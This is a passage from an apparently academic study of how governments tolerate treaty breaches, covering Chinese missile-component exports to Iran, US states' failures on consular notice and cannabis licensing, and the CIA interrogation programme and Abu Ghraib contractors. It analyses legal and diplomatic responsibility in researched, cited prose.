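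China's new promise included export controls on missile technology. It published these in August 2002, with a list of goods modelled on the international guidelines, and issued rules on biological agents and equipment in October. Both came shortly before President Jiang Zemin met President George W. Bush that month, so diplomacy may have motivated them as much as concern about exports. In a 2003 white paper, the government said its lists were almost the same as those of the international control groups.

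China later consolidated this system through the Export Control Law of 2020, which covers nuclear, military and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). In December 2024 a single regulation on dual-use goods replaced the separate rules for missiles, chemicals, biological materials and nuclear dual-use items. Exporters need a licence for controlled goods and must tell the authorities who will use the goods and for what.

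China now had adequate laws, and American complaints shifted to enforcement. In May 2003 the United States banned imports from NORINCO, a state-owned arms conglomerate, for two years because it had sent missile technology to Iran after the new rules came out. NORINCO had been selling Americans more than $100 million of goods a year. By the end of 2005 the Bush administration had sanctioned Chinese entities 15 times, but never the government. Vice Admiral Lowell Jacoby, who ran the Pentagon's intelligence agency, testified in 2004 that "in some cases" Chinese entities worked with Pakistani and Iranian weapons programmes without their government's knowledge. As Kan points out, this implies that in other cases the government knew.

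American officials have since concluded that Beijing no longer takes a direct part in nuclear-related proliferation or the transfer of complete missile systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 briefing. Companies and individuals in China still supply parts, materials and financial services, particularly to Iran and North Korea. The briefing also covers a continuing dispute over civil reactors that China supplies to Pakistan as open state policy. China has built four at Chashma and is working on a fifth, but Washington argues that only the first two are compatible with the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China joined in 2004.

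The move to private traders made the government's role harder to judge. A ministry can call the head of a state-owned company, but a private broker may use several names and shell companies and lie to customs about the goods. A broker can also serve a government that wants the trade to continue without taking part itself.

### Li Fangwei

Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, became the best-known private trader. He was a major supplier to Iran's missile programme from 2006 until at least 2014, according to *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023), an article for the monitoring project Iran Watch. He allegedly sold metals, graphite and guidance components to subsidiaries of Iranian defence organisations that were under UN sanctions.

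Even earlier, in 2004, the US State Department had designated Li's company LIMMT, in the port city of Dalian, according to King's College London's *Wanted* (2014). In April 2009 the United States sanctioned Li himself, and on the same day a New York district attorney indicted him on 118 counts of misusing New York banks to hide his business with Iran. In April 2014 the United States brought federal charges against him, sanctioned eight more entities, and offered a $5 million reward for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

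China did not visibly stop Li during those ten years. He apparently expanded from brokering into manufacturing. Sinotech Dalian, one of the companies that Washington listed in 2014, had a large graphite factory outside the city.

Li may have gone to prison in 2019. In a German documentary released in 2023, undercover journalists telephoned his older brother, who could not reach him, and visited an address in Dalian where a neighbour told them Li was in jail. American officials who had often spoken about Li also stopped doing so around 2019. This evidence is circumstantial, and China has not announced an arrest. If he did go to prison, it could have been for something other than his exports.

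The business seems to have continued without Li. In May 2023 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Xiangjiang Qiao, an alleged employee of Sinotech Dalian. Prosecutors say he helped supply Iran, from March 2019 until at least September 2022, with a grade of graphite used in missiles. The film crew found the factory open, rusty and deserted in August 2021, but two months later a satellite image showed a truck beside its warehouse. Chinese corporate records still listed the company as active in 2023, with at least eight employees. Li's younger brother owned 76 per cent of it.

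### When inaction becomes toleration

Vann Van Diepen, a former senior State Department official, told *Politico* in 2017 that after 20 years, China's failure to stop such transfers "becomes a choice". Even if China did not sponsor them, he said, it had not devoted the priority, effort or resources needed to stop them.

China's failure to act on one warning would not be enough to prove that it deliberately tolerated a private broker's exports. The accusing government may be wrong or may keep its evidence secret, a Chinese court may be unable to convict anyone on a foreign intelligence summary, and investigators need time. These excuses become weaker when the warning names a particular company and it keeps trading for years.

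By 2009, China's reasons for not acting against Li had become weak. His company had been on an American sanctions list for five years, and China had had its own missile export rules for seven. The New York charges concerned bank payments, which are easier to check than intelligence. China rejects unilateral American sanctions and had no duty to enforce them, but the UN resolution had obliged it since 2006 to prevent supplies like Li's.

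Li was also not especially hard to find. The researchers at King's College London traced his front companies through Chinese-language sources, and Chinese databases suggested that the eight entities on the 2014 list were four companies. Chinese regulators could have done the same. Sinotech Dalian had a website and an 80,000-square-metre site, unlike the illegal CFC-11 makers, who worked in unregistered workshops that sometimes moved. By 2014 at the latest, toleration explains China's inaction better than weak policing does, though it is unclear whether the leadership or lower-level officials made that decision.

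Some specialists, such as Lyle Goldstein of Brown University, are more sympathetic to Beijing. Goldstein thinks China has seemed "quite nervous" about such trade, which may be illicit or lack the government's approval, according to Defense Priorities' *China's missile, nuclear secrets still spreading despite promises of non-proliferation, report says* (2026). But a government can dislike a trade and still tolerate it. Shutting down a supplier to Iran may offend a partner and look like obedience to Washington, while leaving it open brings China little trouble beyond American complaints.

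### The American compliance reports

The State Department reports to Congress each year on how far other countries keep their arms control and non-proliferation commitments. The reports' treatment of Chinese missile exports changed abruptly in 2024.

| Edition | Findings on missile-related exports from China |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Chinese entities continued in 2018 to supply controlled items to missile programmes, including those of Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan |
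| 2022 | The United States had sanctioned three entities in China in 2021 over supplies to Iran, North Korea and Syria |
| 2023 | Washington raised a number of cases with Beijing in 2022 and asked it to stop them, but most remained unresolved |
| 2024 | None |
| 2025 | None |

The 2022 finding comes from *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022), and the others come from the Congressional Research Service's 2026 briefing. The 2023 edition matters most for judging China's conduct because it describes specific requests that went largely unanswered.

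The later silence does not mean the exports stopped. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2024) still included the missile guidelines in its scope. In a separate series of reports, the department wrote that Chinese firms and individuals had tried to supply weapons programmes in 2023 and 2024. Washington also announced sanctions over missile-related supplies from China at least six times between April 2024 and May 2025. In April 2026 the department said that entities in China were Iran's primary source for a range of goods used in its ballistic missile programme.

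The department may have dropped the subject for diplomatic reasons, or because other reports covered it. Anyone who relied on the annual compliance report alone would have thought that the problem had ended. China rejects the compliance reports altogether. A foreign ministry spokesman called the United States the biggest disruptor of arms control in response to the 2025 edition, according to China Daily's *US biggest disruptor to international arms control, nonproliferation system* (2025).

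### The dispute over supplies to Iran in 2026

Chinese exports became a wartime issue after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In July Reuters reported that Iran expected a first shipment from an order of up to 400 Chinese shoulder-fired air-defence missile launchers. China's foreign ministry said the report had "no factual ground at all", according to Xinhua's *China refutes groundless report on missile supply to Iran* (2026). If the report was right, the Chinese government almost certainly approved the sale, since these are finished weapons. But the pledge on missile exports would not cover them, because the missiles' range is far below the 300-kilometre threshold.

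The trade in components is larger and harder to classify. The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year* reports that *The Wall Street Journal* used Iranian customs data to identify about 1,300 air shipments of dual-use drone and missile parts from China to Iran's defence ministry in the first half of 2026. Mahan Air, an Iranian airline under American sanctions, flew from three Chinese cities to Tehran four times a week in early March and about 27 times a week by late April. China says it strictly controls dual-use exports.

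Iranian records show what arrived but not what the exporters told Chinese customs. A motor or a GPS device may not need an export licence, and the Chinese paperwork may have listed a different buyer. Even so, the goods left from major airports on an airline that the United States accuses of carrying weapons for Iran, so a Chinese government that wanted to stop the trade would have known to start with that airline's flights.

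Whether the shipments broke a binding rule depends on the status of the UN sanctions. Britain, France and Germany triggered the sanctions' return on 27 September 2025 through snapback, a procedure in the 2015 deal. China and Russia say the procedure was invalid and the underlying resolution expired in October 2025, according to China Daily's *China explains veto on Iran sanctions panel at UN General Assembly* (2026). If they are right, the old duty to prevent supplies to Iran's missile programme no longer exists.

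On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the UN experts who were to monitor the sanctions. The panel had never begun work because the Council had not approved its members, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The American representative said the experts would have exposed forbidden cooperation with Iran. China's veto is consistent with its legal argument, but it removed the body best placed to report impartially on whether Chinese firms were breaking the sanctions and what their government was doing about it.

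President Trump was less severe than his diplomats. When reporters asked him about a claim that Chinese entities had supplied satellite images of a base in Jordan before an Iranian attack killed three American soldiers there, he answered, "They basically do what we do." As in 1996, the United States had other business with China at the time, and Trump was due to receive Xi Jinping in Washington less than two weeks later.

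Trump raised the issue with Xi at their meeting on 24 September, and the American ambassador to Beijing, David Perdue, said China had given assurances that it was not helping Iran. A senior Iranian official said China had assured Tehran that it would not limit their economic, political or military ties, according to AsiaOne's *Trump warns Xi over Chinese support for Iran, receives assurances* (2026). Perdue also said, without explaining what he meant, that the Chinese had already "pulled some things down" after earlier American warnings, as Ravid (2026) reported in *Trump asked Xi to stop supporting Iran*. If Beijing did end some of the support when asked, it could have done so earlier.

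Five days after the meeting, Washington imposed sanctions on 13 people and entities in several countries, including China, for helping Iran to buy weapons and components. One was a Beijing-based representative of Iran's defence ministry who, the US Treasury said, had coordinated purchases of finished weapons (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement*). China would find it harder to claim not to know about a foreign defence ministry's representative in its capital than about a broker in Dalian.

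## US states and treaty duties: consular notice and cannabis

The United States presses China to control companies that Beijing says it did not direct, but it has similar problems at home. Its constitution leaves most policing to the 50 states, and some of them have acted against treaties that bind the whole country. State and local police failed to tell arrested foreigners of their right to contact their consulates, and the federal government tried unsuccessfully to make state courts remedy this. It chose not to stop states from licensing cannabis shops, although a 1961 treaty limits the drug to medical and scientific use. The United States is responsible for both breaches because international law treats a US state, like a Chinese province, as part of the country.

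### What police must tell an arrested foreigner

The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations of 1963 lets consulates help their citizens abroad. Under Article 36, police who arrest a foreigner must tell the person "without delay" that they can have their consulate notified. If the prisoner wants this, the police must notify the consulate, whose staff may visit and arrange a lawyer. In a death penalty case, the consulate can also collect school and medical records from home that might persuade a jury to spare the defendant.

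Complying with the consular notice rule takes almost no effort, since an officer only has to read out a sentence. But the United States has some 18,000 police agencies, most of them local, and many officers had never heard of the rule. Those who had could not always tell who was foreign, because some suspects had lived in the country since childhood and others claimed to be American.

Police also faced few consequences for forgetting to give the notice. In *Sanchez-Llamas v. Oregon* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that courts need not throw out a confession because police failed to give it. The Court also let states apply their procedural default rules, under which a defendant who does not raise an objection at trial or on direct appeal usually loses it. Foreigners can't object in time if nobody has told them about the right.

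At this stage no one was enforcing the duty to give consular notice, but nothing suggests that Washington wanted the police to ignore it. In 1998 the State Department published a guide for police, and it later told the International Court of Justice that it had distributed more than 60,000 copies and 400,000 pocket cards.

### LaGrand and Avena

In 1982 two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, killed a bank manager during a failed robbery in Arizona. The state sentenced them to death without telling them they could contact their consulate. Germany learned of the case only in 1992, when procedural default rules made it too late to raise the lack of notice. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. On 3 March the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep Walter alive until the court had decided the case, and Arizona executed him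 the same day.

The federal government had hardly tried to prevent the execution. It forwarded the order to Arizona's governor without comment, and the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, told the justices that such orders were not binding. In its 2001 judgment, the International Court held that its orders are binding and that the federal government could have done more even in those few hours, for instance by pleading for a delay. The Court also found that the United States had breached Article 36 by not informing the brothers and by using the default rule to block any effective review. If the same thing happened to other Germans facing severe penalties, the United States would have to review their convictions and sentences, though it could choose how.

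Mexico brought a similar complaint on a larger scale. In *Avena* (2004), the Court found that American authorities had failed to inform 51 Mexicans, sentenced to death in nine states, of their consular rights. Mexico wanted the convictions annulled, but the Court ordered only "review and reconsideration", to establish whether the missing notice had harmed each prisoner's defence. It said courts should carry out this review, because a plea to a governor for clemency was not enough on its own.

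### President Bush's memorandum

On 28 February 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to give effect to *Avena* in the 51 cases. *International Law in the American Courts* explains that the courts would have had to hold hearings where the prisoners could argue that the lack of notice had damaged their defence.

A week later the United States withdrew from the Optional Protocol, the agreement under which the International Court had heard both cases. American officials objected that the Court was in effect supervising their country's criminal justice. The United States had itself relied on the protocol when it sued Iran over the Tehran embassy. Washington was trying to obey the *Avena* judgment, which remained in force along with Article 36, but it made sure that no country could use the protocol to bring another such case against it.

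Some states acted without an order. In May 2004 Oklahoma's governor had commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, one of the 51, partly because of *Avena*. Texas refused to cooperate in the case of José Ernesto Medellín, who had lived in the United States since early childhood and took part at 18 in the rape and murder of two girls in Houston. In November 2006 the state's highest criminal court dismissed his application, holding that neither *Avena* nor the memorandum was binding federal law that could override a Texas statute limiting repeated appeals.

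### Why the judgment did not bind Texas

In *Medellín v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2008) agreed with the Texas court by six votes to three. Its reasoning depended on whether the treaties behind *Avena* were self-executing. American courts can apply a self-executing treaty directly, but a non-self-executing one has no effect in court until Congress passes a law to implement it. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the majority held that the Optional Protocol, the UN Charter and the Statute of the International Court were all non-self-executing.

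Chief Justice John Roberts reached this conclusion mainly from their wording. In the protocol, countries accept the International Court's jurisdiction but make no promise about what their own courts will do with its judgments. Under the Charter, each member "undertakes to comply", which Roberts read as a commitment to future action by governments and legislatures. If a country does not comply, the other side can go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts argued that automatic enforcement by state courts would have taken away the choice this arrangement left to the president and Congress. The Statute makes judgments binding only between the countries in a case, and Medellín was an individual. No one had identified a country whose courts treated such judgments as directly binding.

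The Bush administration agreed that *Avena* was not enforceable by itself, but argued that the president could make it enforceable. *Medellín v. Texas and the Ultimate Law School Exam* (2008), a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, records that 81 countries joined briefs supporting the American government's position. The Court rejected that position because only Congress can turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law, and the president's power is to carry out existing laws. Earlier presidents had settled Americans' financial claims against foreign governments, but none had told state courts to reopen final criminal judgments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Can the President Compel Domestic Enforcement of an International Tribunal's Judgment?*, neither the judgment nor the memorandum displaced the state's procedural rules.

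Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that the Constitution makes treaties the supreme law of the land. He warned that the ruling cast doubt on many other treaties with similar provisions for settling disputes. Justice John Paul Stevens voted with the majority but urged Texas to grant the hearing anyway. He wrote that Texas had put the country in breach and that complying would be only a small burden on the state.

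All the justices accepted that *Avena* bound the United States under international law. They disagreed about which American institution had the authority to carry it out, a question that did not affect Mexico's rights.

### The execution of Medellín

In June 2008 the Secretary of State and the Attorney General asked the governor of Texas to arrange the review. Mexico returned to the International Court, and on 16 July the judges ordered the United States to take all measures necessary to prevent the execution of Medellín and four other Mexicans while the new case was pending. The vote was seven to five, according to *Request for Interpretation of the Avena Judgment* (2008). Several dissenters thought there was nothing left to decide, since the United States admitted its duty.

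Texas executed Medellín on 5 August, after the Supreme Court refused that evening, by five votes to four, to delay the execution. The majority observed that a bill to implement *Avena* had been introduced but had gone no further, and that the Justice Department had not asked for a delay. The federal government had never believed that the missing notice harmed Medellín's defence. Its efforts to have Texas hold a hearing were therefore genuine but limited, since it expected him to lose.

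In the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 19 January 2009* (2009), the judges, including the American, unanimously found that the United States had breached the July order. They also held that the duty to provide review under *Avena* was an obligation of result. The United States could choose how to meet it, for instance by passing a law, but obstacles in its own constitution did not release it. Bush's memorandum and his ministers' letter were therefore no defence.

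### What Congress could have done

Congress had the power that the president lacked. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about migratory birds, the Supreme Court held that Congress may pass laws to implement a treaty even on matters it would otherwise leave to the states. A House bill of July 2008 would have let foreigners enforce their Article 36 rights in court, but the House never voted on it. A 2011 bill from Senator Patrick Leahy, which also failed, would have provided federal court review for foreigners on death row whom police had not informed of those rights.

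The Obama administration supported Leahy's bill and asked the Supreme Court to delay the execution of Humberto Leal García, another of the five men in the 2008 order, while Congress considered the bill. The Court refused, again by five to four, and the majority said Congress would already have passed such a law if it had been a real priority. Texas executed Leal that July and two more of the five in 2017 and 2018. The fifth, César Fierro, left prison in 2020 after a Texas court overturned his death sentence.

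Federal power over the states has limits. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order state officers to run a federal programme, so a law commanding every sheriff to enforce a treaty might be unconstitutional. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court overturned a woman's conviction under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. She had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car door and mailbox, and the Court would not apply the law to an ordinary local assault unless Congress had clearly said it should. Neither ruling would have prevented a law giving the 51 Mexicans a review of their cases, because federal courts already review state death sentences.

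Bush's defeat is a good example of Putnam's involuntary defection. But Congress, which is also part of the central government, knew about the breach and had a straightforward remedy that it did not use. The original failure by police went unchecked, while the continuing refusal of hearings after 2008 came closer to a breach that Congress, rather than the president, tolerated.

### What the Single Convention requires

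The United States joined the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs in 1967. Article 4 requires parties to take the measures necessary to limit the production, sale, use and possession of listed drugs, including cannabis, to medical and scientific purposes. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's order *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) lists the other main duties. Governments must license manufacturers and distributors, set quotas, require prescriptions, and report estimates and statistics to an international board. They must also designate where farmers may grow cannabis, and must buy the harvest. Article 36 of the Convention requires parties to make unauthorised dealing a punishable offence, subject to their constitutional limitations.

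These duties concern what governments do about drugs, so illegal dealing alone does not put a country in breach. A licence for a recreational cannabis shop is much harder to defend, because a public authority has approved sales that the Convention requires parties to prevent.

### How prosecutors came to hold back

California legalised medical cannabis in 1996. Voters in Colorado and Washington state approved recreational use in 2012, and the first shops opened in 2014. By December 2025, 28 American jurisdictions had legalised non-medical use and most allowed companies to sell for profit, according to *Cannabis legalization and regulations*, a summary from the UN drugs office (UNODC). The usual American count is 24 states and the District of Columbia; the UN figure probably also includes three island territories.

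All this remained illegal under the Controlled Substances Act, the federal law that implements the Convention. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress could ban even home-grown medical cannabis that a state allowed. The federal government can't force states to keep their own bans, and it has far fewer drug agents than the states have police officers. But it can prosecute shop owners or seize the buildings they rent. When federal prosecutors in California began threatening landlords in 2011, many medical dispensaries closed.

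The Justice Department decided not to do this everywhere. In an October 2009 memorandum, it told prosecutors not to concentrate on patients and suppliers who clearly complied with state medical cannabis laws. In August 2013, after the votes in Colorado and Washington, Deputy Attorney General James Cole extended this restraint to recreational sales. Prosecutors were to concentrate on eight federal concerns, such as sales to minors, profits for gangs and shipments to other states. If a state regulated its industry strictly, they would normally leave the rest to state authorities. Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the Cole memorandum in January 2018, but no general campaign against licensed shops followed.

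Congress put some of this restraint into law. Since the 2015 fiscal year, it has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from implementing their medical cannabis laws. Courts have read this as a ban on prosecuting people who follow those laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). The spending ban does not cover recreational cannabis, so prosecutors can still act against that trade, but recent administrations have not made it a priority.

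The federal government could not plausibly claim ignorance of the cannabis shops, which are licensed, have street addresses and owe federal tax. If the recreational trade breaches the Convention, the federal government decided to tolerate the breach and put that decision in writing.

### The "flexible" interpretation

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of experts that monitors the drug treaties, holds that legalising cannabis for non-medical use contravenes the Convention. Transform, a British group that campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, dates the Board's clear position to 2016 and notes that it relies on Articles 4(c) and 36. The Board repeated this position in its report for 2022, according to the UN Information Service (2023). Cannabis Now's *UN Warns Adult-Use Cannabis in US States Violates International Treaty* reported that the Board also blamed the federal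 government for passively allowing states to legalise.

William Brownfield, the State Department's senior official for drug policy, had set out an American defence in October 2014. He called on countries to respect the drug conventions but interpret them flexibly. He argued that the world had changed since 1961 and that countries should tolerate one another's different drug policies while cooperating against criminal organisations. He asked how he could condemn foreign experiments with legal cannabis when two American states had legalised it.

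The legal argument behind this is that federal law still makes the trade a crime, as Article 36 requires, and the Convention does not oblige prosecutors to pursue every offender. Every country drops minor cases to concentrate on serious ones. The US Constitution also prevents the federal government from making states punish cannabis users, and Article 36 allows for constitutional limits.

This works fairly well for a person caught with a small amount, but badly for a licensed industry. Discretion over individual cases does not easily cover leaving a whole trade alone for more than a decade. The treaty allows for constitutional limits in its article on punishment but not in Article 4, and in any case *Raich* had confirmed that Congress could ban the trade. The federal ban also does not undo the states' licences, which count as acts of the United States.

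Canada was more candid when it legalised recreational cannabis nationally in 2018, with its foreign minister acknowledging that this would contravene the drug conventions. Bolivia lawfully resolved a similar conflict over coca leaf by leaving the Single Convention and rejoining in 2013 with a reservation allowing traditional uses such as chewing.

The Board can ask a government for explanations and publicise its failings, but it is not a court, and no country has sued the United States over cannabis. The INCB (2026), in its annual report for 2025, says that members of the UN drugs commission increasingly disagree over how the conventions apply to non-medical cannabis. The commission had always adopted resolutions by consensus, but in 2024 it voted on two. In 2025 members demanded votes on every draft resolution.

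### Federal rescheduling in 2026

American drug law sorts controlled substances into five schedules, with the tightest controls in Schedule I. In December 2025 President Trump told officials to move cannabis to Schedule III. The following April the Justice Department (2026) immediately moved federally approved cannabis medicines and cannabis covered by state medical licences, and announced a hearing on moving the rest.

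The Justice Department relied on the Single Convention to loosen cannabis controls quickly. The Controlled Substances Act lets the Attorney General skip the normal scheduling procedure when a treaty requires control of a drug. Congress created this power to keep the country in compliance with its treaties, but the department could use it to loosen controls because the Convention permits medical use and leaves governments some choice over how to regulate it.

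The Convention requires a government agency to buy the cannabis harvest, so under the order the DEA will buy each registered grower's crop at a nominal price and sell it back at the same price plus a fee. Until the sale is complete, the grower must store the crop where the DEA can inspect it. On 30 October 2026 the agency registered its first medical cannabis businesses, more than 900 dispensaries in seven states, according to ABC News' *DEA approvals could bring big tax benefits for medical marijuana businesses* (2026). Nearly 7,000 other businesses had applied.

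The Board's secretariat told Cannabis & Tech Today early in the year that rescheduling would not appear to contravene the conventions, but that allowing non-medical use remained inconsistent with them. It also warned that medical programmes should not become a cover for general legalisation. That may be hard to prevent, because many states have merged their medical and recreational industries and the DEA has not made clear how it will treat businesses that serve both.

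The wider change was still undecided in November. MMJ BioPharma (2026), a company that wants to develop cannabis medicines, had asked a federal appeals court in May to review the April order. In September a court let rescheduling go ahead (Angell, *Court allows cannabis rescheduling to proceed*, 2026). The hearing lasted 11 days, and the parties filed their last briefs by 6 November, ahead of the judge's decision (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026).

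Even a complete move to Schedule III would not legalise recreational sales under federal law, so it would not settle the dispute with the Board. The April order makes the American defence harder to sustain, because it lists the limit to medical and scientific purposes among the country's treaty obligations and says that the DEA is meeting this obligation by restricting the change to medical cannabis. Having treated the limit as binding in that order, Washington would struggle to argue that it is flexible enough to allow recreational shops in 24 states.

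### How the two breaches look from abroad

Mexico had good evidence that the Bush administration wanted to comply with *Avena*. The president had ordered hearings, his lawyers had argued for them in the Supreme Court, and his cabinet secretaries had written to Texas. Mexico could also see that compliance required an act of Congress. None of this helped Medellín, and a foreign government has little reason to care which branch was responsible. It might reasonably conclude that an American president's promise about policing or criminal justice is less reliable than a statute. The administration also made its good faith less convincing by choosing to withdraw from the Optional Protocol.

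Other governments have less direct cause to complain about cannabis, because no foreigner dies and most of the product stays in the United States. But they can't attribute the breach to weakness, because the federal government had the power to act against the shops and announced that it would not use it. A government that dislikes some other treaty duty may take this as permission to interpret that duty flexibly too.

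The United States has not given other countries the same latitude. Each year the president names countries that have "failed demonstrably" to make substantial efforts to meet their obligations under drug control agreements. The September 2025 list included Colombia, whose government was fighting armed groups for control of some coca-growing areas. Colombian officials could fairly point out that Colorado licenses cannabis growers even though no armed group prevents the state from shutting them down.

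## US contractors and the ban on torture: Abu Ghraib and the CIA programme

In the consular and cannabis disputes, the federal government failed or declined to restrain the states. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans abused detainees in prisons that the federal government ran itself. The CIA held suspected terrorists at secret sites abroad, and the US Army held thousands of Iraqis at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad. Both used private contractors as interrogators. Senior officials approved the CIA's methods in advance, but nobody has shown that they ordered the worst abuses at Abu Ghraib.

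### What the Convention requires

The United States ratified the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) in 1994. Article 1 defines torture as the intentional infliction of severe physical or mental pain for purposes such as obtaining information, punishment or intimidation. An official must be involved, but someone else may inflict the pain at the official's instigation or with the official's "consent or acquiescence". A hired interrogator can therefore commit torture under this definition.

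Article 2 allows no exceptions to the ban on torture, even in war or a public emergency, and an order from a superior is no justification. States must take effective measures to prevent torture in any territory under their jurisdiction. They must make torture a crime, train everyone involved in custody or interrogation, and keep their interrogation rules under review. They must investigate promptly if there are reasonable grounds to believe that torture has occurred, prosecute or extradite suspects where the evidence supports it, and give victims an enforceable right to compensation. Article 16 extends the duties to prevent and investigate to cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture.

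A state can therefore commit a further breach by failing to deal with the abuse after it has stopped. The UN Committee against Torture, the expert body that monitors the Convention, considers that amnesties and other obstacles to prosecution violate the absolute ban on torture.

### How the CIA programme began

On 17 September 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the CIA to capture and detain suspected terrorists. The authorisation did not provide for coercive interrogation, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), which draws on more than six million pages of CIA records.

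The coercive methods came from two contract psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen. They had worked at a US Air Force school that teaches personnel to withstand interrogation if captured, but neither had experience as an interrogator. In July 2002 they proposed using the school's methods on Abu Zubaydah, the CIA's first detainee. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told the agency it could go ahead if the Justice Department found the methods lawful. The department did so on 1 August. A year later Vice President Dick Cheney and other senior officials reaffirmed the programme.

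Bush's role is less clear. According to CIA records, nobody from the agency briefed him on the specific techniques until April 2006, yet he wrote in his memoirs that he had approved them in 2002. The discrepancy affects his personal responsibility, but the programme was a deliberate breach by the state in either case, because the CIA is part of the central government and members of the cabinet knew what it was doing.

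Mitchell and Jessen carried out interrogations themselves and also assessed whether detainees could psychologically withstand more of the methods the two men were paid to use. In 2005 they founded a company, and the CIA handed over most of the work to it. By 2008 contractors made up 85 per cent of the programme's workforce. The company's contract was worth more than $180 million with all its options, and the CIA had paid it $81 million by the time the agency ended the contract in 2009. The CIA also agreed to cover the company's legal costs, and paid more than $1 million under that agreement.

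### The Senate report and the CIA's reply

The CIA held at least 119 people and used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on 39 of them. It kept some detainees awake for up to 180 hours, usually standing or in painful positions, and slammed others against walls. At one site, lack of heating probably contributed to a detainee's death. The agency wrongfully held at least 26 of the 119, according to The Irish Times' *US Senate Intelligence Committee torture report*.

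Seven of the 39 detainees subjected to the CIA's interrogation techniques produced no intelligence. The Senate Intelligence Committee also examined 20 successes that the CIA had credited to the techniques, and found the agency's claims wrong in fundamental respects. TIME reported that the CIA disputed the committee's findings on all but two. CIA director John Brennan acknowledged mistakes but said that the interrogations had produced intelligence that saved lives.

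The report had political weaknesses too. The Senate Intelligence Committee adopted it by nine votes to six. Committee staff interviewed no CIA officials, because a criminal investigation was under way and the agency would not compel people to talk. The committee's minority members had withdrawn from the study because they feared key witnesses would refuse to speak. They later recalled that Brennan had privately called the study a "prosecutor's brief", according to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014).

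Most of this argument is about whether the techniques worked, which doesn't matter under the Convention because Article 2 has no exception for torture that produces useful information. The report did not rule on legality or call the techniques torture. The committee's chairwoman, Dianne Feinstein, called them torture in her foreword, as a personal conclusion. In 2014, the European Court of Human Rights found that the CIA's treatment of a detainee in Poland was torture and held Poland responsible for helping.

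### How lawyers redefined torture

The US law that implements the Convention makes it a crime for anyone acting under official authority abroad to commit an act "specifically intended" to cause severe pain or suffering. In a memorandum of 1 August 2002, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, interpreted each part of that definition narrowly. It argued that physical pain was severe only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure, and that mental harm had to last for months or years. It also argued that an interrogator who knew that severe pain would follow, but whose aim was to get information, might lack the necessary intent.

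The lawyers added that necessity or self-defence might excuse torture, and that Congress could not restrict interrogations that the president ordered in wartime. A second memorandum that day approved ten methods for interrogating Abu Zubaydah. One was waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on the prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning.

These arguments were weak as readings of the Convention. The organ-failure standard came from an American law on health benefits, and Article 2 excludes necessity as a defence. In 2005 the same office argued that Article 16, which bans cruel treatment, did not apply to the CIA's prisons because they lay outside American jurisdiction. Under that reading, the government could have avoided the ban by choosing where to hold prisoners.

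A government that wants to do what a treaty forbids can leave the treaty, hide the facts or reinterpret the words. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons. The United States kept its CIA prisons secret, but it also reinterpreted the ban on torture. This allowed President Bush to tell reporters in 2005 that "we do not torture", and CIA officers could expect protection from prosecution if they stayed within government lawyers' advice.

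The memoranda also made it harder to assign responsibility. The Justice Department relied on the CIA's account of the techniques, the prisons and the effects on detainees. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that this account was inaccurate in important respects and that the department did not verify it. CIA officers could therefore cite the lawyers' approval in their defence, and the lawyers could reply that the CIA had misinformed them.

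Some of the lawyers may have believed what they wrote. Feinstein recalled the pervasive fear of late 2001, when political leaders and the public encouraged the CIA to do whatever it could to prevent another attack. But a government that trusts its reading of a treaty can defend it in public, as American officials did with their flexible approach to cannabis. The Justice Department kept the torture memoranda secret, and withdrew the first one soon after it leaked in June 2004. The replacement dropped the organ-failure standard but said in a footnote that the methods already approved remained lawful. The department had probably started from that conclusion, since it kept it after dropping the main argument for it.

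### The contract interrogators at Abu Ghraib

In 2003 the Army had too few interrogators in Iraq, so the government hired some from CACI Premier Technology, a company in Virginia. An Interior Department official in Arizona issued the contract. CACI worried that many of its recruits were not properly qualified, according to *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*, a March 2026 ruling by the Fourth Circuit federal appeals court in a lawsuit by former detainees. The Army's inspector general later found that 11 of 31 contract interrogators in Iraq had no formal training in military interrogation.

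The contract and the Army's organisation charts put CACI's staff under military command, but the court found that in practice there was a "command vacuum". The Army did not adequately supervise the contractors, who gave orders to the military police guarding the prisoners. Between October and December 2003, guards stripped detainees, sexually assaulted some of them, threatened them with dogs and forced them to hold painful positions.

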